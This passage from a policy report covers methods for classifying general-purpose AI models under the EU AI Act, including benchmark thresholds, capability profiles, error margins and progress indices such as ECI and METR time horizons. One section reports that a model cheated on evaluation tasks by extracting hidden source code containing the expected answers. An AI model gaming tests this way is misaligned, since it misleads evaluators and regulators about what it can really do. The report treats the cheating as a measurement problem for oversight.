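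A threshold of 4.0 also fits badly with the Act. Recital 98 says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained with self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general. Llama-3.2-1B is about that size but scores only 1.61. Burden and colleagues tested thresholds between 3 and 4 partly to limit how many models would qualify, but limiting that number is not a purpose of the recital. The 10²³ FLOP criterion that the European Commission uses is also much more inclusive.

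A level of 4.0 also has no fixed meaning in human terms, because nobody has yet calibrated the ADeLe levels against people, although the protocol recommends doing so. For now, a regulator would do better to set the threshold using models whose status is clear. A threshold of about 1.5 would include every model in the study whose developer had trained it to follow instructions.

### Deciding whether a model has high-impact capabilities

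Hobbhahn and colleagues start from benchmark percentages instead of a profile and combine them using principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises many related measurements with a few numbers. On a graph with one axis for each benchmark and one point for each model, the points form a long, thin cloud, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest after each axis is rescaled to the same spread. A model's score is its position along that direction, which Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret as its general capability.

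They illustrated the method with 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (academic and professional knowledge), GPQA-diamond (expert science), MATH-level-5 (hard mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The first component accounted for 69% of the variance, and the next two for 18% and 6%. If M, G, L and H stand for a model's results on the four benchmarks, in the order listed and each expressed as a number from 0 to 1, the formula is

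Score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

The threshold is the score of a reference model that the regulator considers borderline. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as an example, which gives a threshold of 0.99. A hypothetical model would be scored like this.

| Benchmark | Result | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.75 | 2.60 | 1.95 |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.55 | 3.27 | 1.80 |
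| MATH-level-5 | 0.60 | 2.30 | 1.38 |
| HumanEval | 0.90 | 1.98 | 1.78 |
| Constant | | | −5.25 |
| **Score** | | | **1.66** |

This model is well above the threshold. GPT-4o, the reference model that defines the threshold, falls just below it, because the published formula uses rounded weights and gives it a score of 0.98. A regulator should publish the unrounded weights and calculate the threshold with the same formula.

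The weights are less informative than they look. GPQA-diamond has the largest weight mainly because models' results on it vary less, and after rescaling, the four benchmarks contribute nearly equally, between 23% and 26% each. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore suggest that a simpler version could use a plain average, which they think would lose very little. The hypothetical model averages 0.70 and GPT-4o 0.64, so the result is the same. The plain average seems preferable because an official can explain it to a court and its weights don't change whenever someone adds models to the table.

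Both versions let strengths make up for weaknesses. A model with results of 0.70, 0.62, 0.40 and 0.85 would score 1.20 and pass, although it does worse than GPT-4o on every benchmark except GPQA-diamond. Article 3(64) leaves open whether such a model "matches" the most advanced ones, and the formula settles this by arithmetic.

Hobbhahn and colleagues also checked how stable the ranking was. Removing any one benchmark reversed the order of between 18 and 23 of the 528 possible pairs of models. That is reassuring for a ranking, but a classification could still change if the threshold falls between the two models in one of those pairs.

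#### Screening out weaker models

Testing every model on every benchmark would be wasteful, so Hobbhahn and colleagues propose three stages, with cut-offs that they describe as illustrative:

1. Test the model on MMLU-Pro. Below 65%, assume that it does not have high-impact capabilities.
2. Test it on GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5. Below 40% and 45% respectively, make the same assumption.
3. Run the remaining benchmarks and calculate the overall score.

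In their own data, 19 of the 33 models would stop at the first stage. The second stage is ambiguous about whether one low result is enough to exclude a model. Llama-3.1-405B is below the cut-off only on GPQA-diamond, and Claude 3 Opus only on MATH-level-5. Both end up below 0.99 anyway, but if one low result were enough, the model that scored 1.20 would drop out because of its 40% in mathematics. A regulator should require both results to be low.

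Screening can also exempt a strong model because of a technical fault. DeepSeek-R1, a leading reasoning model at the time, kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. It scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro and ranked 31st out of 33, so the first stage would have exempted it. The results also list Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, at 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview. That score is almost certainly wrong, and may be one of the few missing values that the researchers filled in statistically. They call the exercise a proof of concept and say that a real version would have to be far more rigorous. Evaluators should check a surprisingly low score for technical faults before using it to exempt a model.

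#### Why current models crowd near the top

A model that answers everything correctly scores 4.90. OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, had already reached 3.11.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 |
| Invented model E | 90% | 90% | 98% | 98% | 4.23 |
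| Invented model F | 93% | 95% | 99% | 99% | 4.51 |
| Perfect score | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.90 |

The gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini was 2.1 points, and every improvement since then has to fit into the remaining 1.8. The leading models of 2026 are much stronger than o3-mini, so most of them probably score above 4. Model F might be far better than model E at difficult work and still lead by only 0.28 points. Mislabelled questions shrink the usable range further, because a model can lose marks for giving the right answer.

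With GPT-4o as the reference, many unremarkable models would now qualify. With a current leading model as the reference, whether a model qualifies could depend on a handful of questions. Hobbhahn and colleagues expected this problem. In 2025 they suspected that HumanEval was already saturated, recommended reviewing the benchmarks and thresholds every six months, and suggested adding two tests of longer programming and machine-learning tasks. They also wrote that o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference by July 2025. The choice of reference matters a lot, since nine of the 33 models reach GPT-4o's score but only two reach o1-preview's.

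A regulator with demand-rated profiles could instead compare a new model with the reference model on each scale. This would avoid the fixed maximum, but only if the battery had enough items that leading models still fail.

### Deciding when a modified model is new

Developers update their models and other companies adapt them, so regulators must decide when a modified model counts as new in law. If every small change counted, providers would constantly have to repeat the assessment, but if none did, a provider could get a weak model assessed and then greatly improve it. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how much the model's behaviour has changed.

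Their preferred method compares capability profiles from before and after the change, using the same four domains as Burden and colleagues. They add up the sizes of the differences, whether rises or falls, to get a total called the L1 distance.

| | Attention | Comprehension | Abstraction | Reasoning | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | |
| First update | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
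| Second update | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1.2 |

The total grows with each update, so a provider can't hide a large change by splitting it into several small ones, as long as the regulator always compares the model with the version it originally assessed. If the regulator used only the largest single difference, the distance would still be 0.6 after the second update.

The L1 distance treats a loss of ability like a gain, so a developer who made a model worse in every domain might have to register it as new. It also counts measurement error as change. If an evaluator tested the same model twice, with a different 100 items per domain each time, the distance between the two profiles would average about 0.6, assuming the margin of ±0.26 of a level calculated earlier. The regulator should therefore test the original and modified models on the same items, test the original twice to see how much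 the distance varies by chance, and set the threshold well above that.

#### Comparing individual answers

Two versions of a model can have identical profiles and still answer many questions differently. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probability agreement) that detects this. Suppose that both versions answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. By chance alone, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would pick the same wrong option on about 1%, for an expected agreement of 65%. If they actually agree on 90%, then

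CAPA = (0.90 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.71

A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, which an outside evaluator may not be able to see.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles to CAPA because a general-purpose model is defined by its breadth, and CAPA depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. That dependence can help a regulator concerned with systemic risk. For example, extra training on virology might barely affect a general profile but would probably show up in a comparison of answers to virology questions. Both methods might miss the removal of a model's safeguards, because that changes the model's propensities more than its capabilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave propensity profiles to future work, which is a serious gap.

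#### The rule in force

The Commission's guidelines use training compute instead. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other GPAI models, according to Freshfields. Technology's Legal Edge describes the one-third rule as a presumption within a case-by-case assessment, which would leave regulators more room to act on a powerful modification that used little compute.

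Such modifications are realistic. The reasoning phase of DeepSeek-R1's training, for example, used about a fifth of the total compute, or 25% of the compute used before it. If another company had carried out that phase, its modification would have stayed below the one-third threshold. Quantisation can also change a model's behaviour, and it requires no training.

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider compute one of several possible proxies for how much a modification changes a model's profile. The others include cost and the amount and variety of data, and they want someone to test them all. An evaluator would apply one kind of modification to several models at different strengths, measure how their profiles change, and use a proxy only if it predicted the change. Until someone does this, the one-third rule is a convenient way to decide which modifications to ignore, but a regulator should be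 able to examine smaller ones when there is a specific reason for concern.

Better prompts, tools and harnesses can raise a model's scores so much that a regulator may need to repeat its tests even if the model is legally the same. In this study, they do not count as changes to the model.

### A decision rule for uncertain scores

All these methods produce an estimate, and a threshold can turn a small error in the estimate into the wrong classification. The studies acknowledge the problem near the threshold but don't solve it. A regulator could use this procedure:

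1. Before testing, publish the threshold, the rule for combining scores and the method for calculating the margin of error.
2. If the whole range of plausible scores is on one side of the threshold, classify the model accordingly.
3. If the range includes the threshold, test the model on more items, starting with the part of the test that contributes most to the uncertainty.
4. If the result is still unclear, decide according to who has to prove the point. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the legal presumption stands unless the provider shows that the model is clearly below the threshold. Below 10²⁵, the Commission should designate the model only if it has other evidence, such as specialised tests or a very large number of users.

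For the principal-component score, the margin of error near the GPT-4o threshold of 0.99 is about ±0.25. Most of it comes from GPQA-diamond, which has the largest weight but only 198 questions. The hypothetical model, at 1.66, is clearly above the threshold. Qwen2.5-72B (1.11), Mistral Large (0.94) and GPT-4o mini (0.80) are too close to it to classify. For these three models, the regulator would learn most from additional expert science questions. Adding questions like those in MMLU-Pro, which already has about 12,000, would hardly help.

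Margins of error affect the three-out-of-four-domains rule more than they affect an average. A model might score 4.1, 4.1, 4.1 and 3.0, each with a margin of ±0.26. Each of the three higher scores has about a 77% chance of truly being above 4, but there is only a 46% chance that all three are. So although the model's measured scores pass, it more likely than not should have failed. An official who uses this rule should therefore calculate the chance that the model passes overall, as well as checking each domain.

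### Which mistake is worse

The second and third steps of the procedure treat both kinds of mistake alike, but their consequences differ. If missing a qualifying model is four times as harmful as wrongly including one, a regulator should act whenever the chance that the model qualifies is above 1 in 5:

minimum chance = cost of wrongly including / (cost of wrongly including + cost of missing)

If the estimates are unbiased and the threshold is fixed, Mistral Large has about a 35% chance of truly being above 0.99, and GPT-4o mini has about a 7% chance. The regulator would pursue Mistral Large and leave GPT-4o mini alone. This is a good way to decide which models to investigate further, but it isn't a sufficient basis for a formal designation, since a provider could point out that its model probably does not qualify.

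For the general-purpose category, missing a model is worse than wrongly including one. A missed model is not subject to the systemic-risk duties or to evaluation under Article 92, while the provider of a wrongly included model mainly faces documentation and copyright duties. The threshold for inclusion should therefore be low.

For high-impact capabilities, the harm from missing a model is closer to the harm from wrongly including one. If the Commission misses a model, its provider has no duty under the Act to assess systemic risks or report serious incidents, and if the provider has published the weights, nobody can take them back. But wrongly including a model imposes real costs on a developer that may be small, and it spreads the AI Office's staff across harmless models, making them more likely to overlook a dangerous one. Now that enforcement has begun, providers also risk fines of up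 to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

A wrongly included provider can contest the decision, but the public can't contest an omission it doesn't know about. This is a reason to lean slightly towards inclusion in borderline cases and to review them on a fixed date.

### Criticism and official follow-up

As of October 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted any of the three methods. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, a version of Burden and colleagues' work, appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, but acceptance there does not imply official approval.

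The Commission seems more likely to change the compute threshold first. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal note seen by the news service MLex. A review of the compute threshold was a priority for 2026, while the criteria for systemic risk were among the items the Commission had "de-prioritised". It was unclear whether that ruled out adopting the criteria during the year.

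Even the threshold review was uncertain two months later. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had called for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi describes a conflict between keeping up with the technology and giving companies predictable rules. Capability scores would worsen that conflict, because a provider can't know in advance what its model, or the next reference model, will score.

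Hobbhahn and colleagues say that nobody has fully demonstrated what the principal component means, and they leave open whether their method would qualify as a suitable technical tool under Article 51. A regulator who relies on it in an individual case will therefore have to justify the method as well as the threshold.

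## Tracking progress when tests and systems keep changing

A classification describes one model on one date, but the EU AI Act compares models with the most advanced ones, which improve every few months. To track that progress over several years, a regulator needs a continuous series of scores. Such a series is hard to maintain because developers withdraw old models, tests become too easy for new models, and evaluators change their software.

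### How quickly a test wears out

In 14 months, AI systems went from solving almost none of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, to solving nearly all of it. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, while GPT-5.5 reached about 75% and Claude Fable 5, released in June, reached 88%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that leading systems score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them.

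The first and last scores come from different versions of the test. The original had 50 problems, and Epoch's corrected version of June 2026 had 43, after a revision that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections explain little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% would have meant about 9% on the remaining problems.

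Percentages also understate progress when scores are near 100%. On a logistic curve, going from 88% to 97.6% is as large a gain as going from 5% to 23%. But on a test of 43 problems, the first gain is only about four more correct answers, which could be luck.

Once a test is saturated, the leading models fail too few items to show how capable they are, so it is too late to link the test's scores properly to those of its replacement. A regulator should probably start work on the replacement when the first leading models score above about 80%.

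### Joining an old test to a new one

Linking means estimating how scores on a new test correspond to scores on the old one, so that both can be reported on one scale. One way is to keep some of the old items, perhaps a quarter, in the new test. If the same models average 70% on the old items and 60% on the new ones, the new items are harder and the evaluator can correct for that. This takes little extra work, but the old items have had longer to leak into training data. If models have learned them, the new items will look harder than they are, and the correction will inflate every later score.

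The other way is to run the same reference models on both tests. Suppose three of them get these ability scores.

| Reference model | Old test | New test | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 3.1 | 2.8 | +0.3 |
| H | 3.8 | 3.6 | +0.2 |
| J | 4.4 | 4.0 | +0.4 |
| **Average** | | | **+0.3** |

A new model that scores 4.6 on the new test would therefore get 4.9 on the old scale. The three corrections have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the 95% margin for their average is

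4.30 × 0.1 / √3 = ±0.25

The multiplier is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96 because the spread is estimated from only three models. If the new model's own score has a margin of ±0.26, the combined margin is √(0.25² + 0.26²), or ±0.36. Ten reference models with the same spread would cut the linking margin from ±0.25 to ±0.07.

The errors also build up. After four replacements, each linked with three models, the linking margin would be about ±0.5 of a level. The regulator can limit this by running some of the earliest reference models directly on the newest test.

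When a test changes, a single correction to the scores works only if weak and strong models need roughly the same one. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, found that they needed different corrections when it replaced part of its test in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) expanded the test from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. These are some of the results, in minutes.

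| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR lists both values for seven models. The values for the two GPT-4 versions fell by about half and those for the five newer models rose by about 23%, which made progress look faster. The average change across all seven is about −4% (using geometric means), so an official who saw only the average would conclude that the new tasks made no difference. A regulator should publish the correction for every reference model as well as the average.

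METR had estimates for 33 models on the old tasks but could not re-run every model, partly because developers had withdrawn some. Reference models should therefore include several whose weights anyone can download, and the regulator should keep its own copies.

METR changed its testing software at the same time, but it ran five models on the old tasks in both programs. GPT-4o's result fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Three models tested on the new tasks got nearly the same results in both programs. METR concluded from these runs that the software accounted for a fairly small part of the shift.

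### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links dozens of benchmarks at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which resembles item response theory but treats a whole benchmark as if it were one item:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. This example uses Ho and colleagues' capability estimates and two invented benchmarks, with α set to 4.

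| Model | Capability | Easy benchmark (difficulty 1.5) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 60% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 75% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 99% | 65% |

The easy benchmark separates the two older models, and the hard one separates GPT-5 from both. Scores from models tested on both benchmarks put the two on a common scale, so the index can compare GPT-4 with GPT-5 even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations.

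The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes two points on its public index, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The values below come from Epoch's data of 1 September 2026, except for GPT-6 Astra's, which Epoch published later that month.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
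| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | |

Epoch estimates that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. It also publishes a range in which it expects the next leading model to score. For early September 2026 the range was 162.0 to 170.8, so Astra's 167 was a big advance but within the expected range.

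Epoch estimates everything together, so new data can change an old model's score. In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro, and both had risen by more than a point by September. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 154.0 in Epoch AI's earlier edition to 153.1. These changes are well within the intervals, but 1.5 points is more than a month of progress at the current rate. A regulator should compare scores only within one edition and keep a copy of any edition it uses in a decision.

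The choice of benchmarks affects the index too. Splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight without changing the questions. Many of the scores come from outside sources that used different harnesses. Ho and colleagues also think the set leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

Ho and colleagues tested whether the method could detect a sudden acceleration in progress. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months, but when the rate had not changed, it still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average. If progress sped up in one period out of ten and the method detected it every time, there would be about 3.4 false alarms for every real one. Ho and colleagues sensibly recommend using the method only to decide what to investigate.

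### METR's time horizon

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is how long a skilled person would take, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. If t is a task's length and h is the model's horizon, the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The length of task that a model completes 80% of the time is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours and an illustrative β of 0.6, that is only 1.2 hours. An official who needs reliable performance should ask for the 80% figure.

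The time horizon is easier to picture than an index score, but it covers a narrower range of work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Models do worse on messier work. METR expects horizons in other fields to differ greatly.

METR summarises progress as the time the horizon takes to double. This table uses its estimates from January 2026.

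| Starting point | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (old estimates for the earliest models) | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | About 17 times |

Anyone who quotes a doubling time should give the starting year and the version of the test. In a forecast based on the last row, the horizon would grow almost five times as much in a year as in one based on the first row.

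In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its formula that had made the curves slightly too flat. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) then examined how much other choices mattered. Using only the private tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of a handful of public tasks on AI research, which Anthropic said it had not trained on. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were better, because the curve became steeper.

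The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended even more on a scoring rule. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated its horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
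| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three robust. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond its competitors. The model's ECI score of 161.1, about two points below the trend for its release date, is consistent with that judgment. A regulator should count cheating as failure when it wants to know whether a model can do the task as set, and report the cheating rate as a separate finding about propensity.

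METR's test is also running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, the latest entry in the tracker's log, in May 2026, it warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable. Regulators can therefore currently learn little from the series about how much the strongest models have improved.

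### Extending a fixed demand scale

ADeLe's scales should be the easiest to keep using as tests change, because an evaluator can rate new items with the existing rubrics and add them to the battery without statistically linking two tests.

The weak point is the top level, which covers everything from 5 upwards. Suppose a model solves 80% of the level 5 items. Its ability is about 5.9 if its curve has a slope of 1.5, but about 6.8 if the slope is 0.75, and the battery has no harder items to show which slope is correct.

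Someone will have to divide that top level and write rubrics for levels 6 and 7. By ADeLe's tenfold rule of thumb, only 1 person in 100,000 could meet a level 6 demand, so evaluators can't confirm the new levels by testing the public. Specialists would have to write the rubrics, and evaluators could then check that models fail more often as the level rises. The old levels should stay as they are. Weaker reference models should get almost the same scores on the extended battery as before. If they don't, the extension has changed the scale.

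The ratings can also change over time, because the language model that produces them will eventually be withdrawn or replaced. Before switching, the evaluator should have the old and new raters score the same few hundred items. If the new rater's scores average 0.2 of a level higher, the regulator needs to correct for the difference, as it would for a new test.

### What a single index loses

| Series | Most useful for | What it hides | What limits it |
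|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | The overall pace across developers and years | Which capabilities improved | Too few hard benchmarks that many models have taken |
| METR's time horizon | Whether models can complete longer pieces of work | Progress outside software and related fields | Too few long tasks |
| Demand scales | Which capabilities improved, and by how much | Long tasks and the use of tools | Too few items at the top level |

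Ho and colleagues found signs that a single index score leaves out differences in what models do well. Claude models did better than their index scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but several did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. An official concerned about software attacks would care about the coding result, but the index combines it with other results and so doesn't show it.

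Suppose a profile has eight scales, and a new model gains a full level in planning and nothing elsewhere. With a margin of ±0.37 for a difference on one scale, the gain of 1.0 in planning is well outside the margin. But the average across all eight scales rises by only 0.125, which is within its margin of about ±0.13, so a regulator looking only at the average could mistake the gain for noise.

A profile also gives more false alarms. If each of the eight scales has a 5% chance of showing a change when capability has not changed, and the errors are independent, there is a 34% chance that at least one scale will give a false alarm. A regulator should confirm a surprising rise on new test items before acting on it.

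### Progress before release

All three series mostly follow public models, which may lag behind what developers have in-house. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

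*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

Epoch's public series shows steady growth over the same period. Both findings can be true, because one company can speed up without moving the overall frontier much, and Epoch's data don't include Anthropic's internal models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had barely changed, apart from a jump at Mythos. Regulators should therefore ask providers for confidential results from their strongest internal models, run on the same tests and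 harness as their public ones.

### A schedule for testing and review

Epoch's data include more than 50 models released between late January and mid-August 2026, but only four of them set a new high. A METR evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, so a regulator can't run every test on every model. It could divide the work like this.

| Occasion | Work |
|---|---|
| Any new general-purpose model or major update | A short automated battery in the standard harness, with one stored reference model run alongside to reveal faults in the setup |
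| A model at or near the frontier | A full profile on private items in both harnesses, a set of long tasks, and a check of the logs for cheating, in addition to direct tests for the Code's four risks |
| Every six months | A review of the tests, links, ratings and triggers |

The evaluator has to decide each time what counts as the system. Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked some test prompts, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that evaluators could either count these refusals as failures or let Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, recorded this substitution on roughly 8% of its tasks. If Fable 5 would have solved 90% of those tasks and Opus 4.8 solves 60%, substitution lowers the overall score by 2.4 percentage points, while counting refusals as failures lowers it by 7.2. Either rule is acceptable for describing the public product, but the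 regulator shouldn't switch between them within a series.

At the six-month review, the regulator should replace items that nearly every leading model solves, compare results on public and private items, and re-run the reference models to estimate the new link and its error. It should also have people re-rate a sample of items, recalculate the earlier scores, and keep the previous edition. The front page should show the dates of all ratings, since readers could otherwise mistake old ones, such as the OECD's from November 2024, for current ones. Six months may be too long for a single benchmark. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from 75% with an April model to 97.6% with a September one, so the regulator should bring the review forward when a model scores above 80% on a benchmark.

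Some changes should trigger a specialised assessment without waiting for the review:

- The model's index score is above the range forecast for its release date. Epoch's range for 1 January 2027 is 166.2 to 176.4. If the trend holds, about 1 in 20 new leading models will exceed the upper limit by chance.
- The model beats the best earlier result on a relevant scale by more than the margin of error, and the lead holds on fresh items.
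- It solves more than about 80% of the items at the highest level, so the profile can no longer show how capable it is.
- One specialised result runs well ahead of the general trend, as Mythos Preview's cyber results did.
- The provider adds powerful tools or longer memory, removes safeguards, or publishes the weights, even if the model itself is the same.
- The model cheats much more than earlier ones, or its score changes severalfold with the treatment of cheating.

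The regulator should write each trigger so that an outsider can tell whether a model has reached it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July 2026 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published that view in November, almost four months later.
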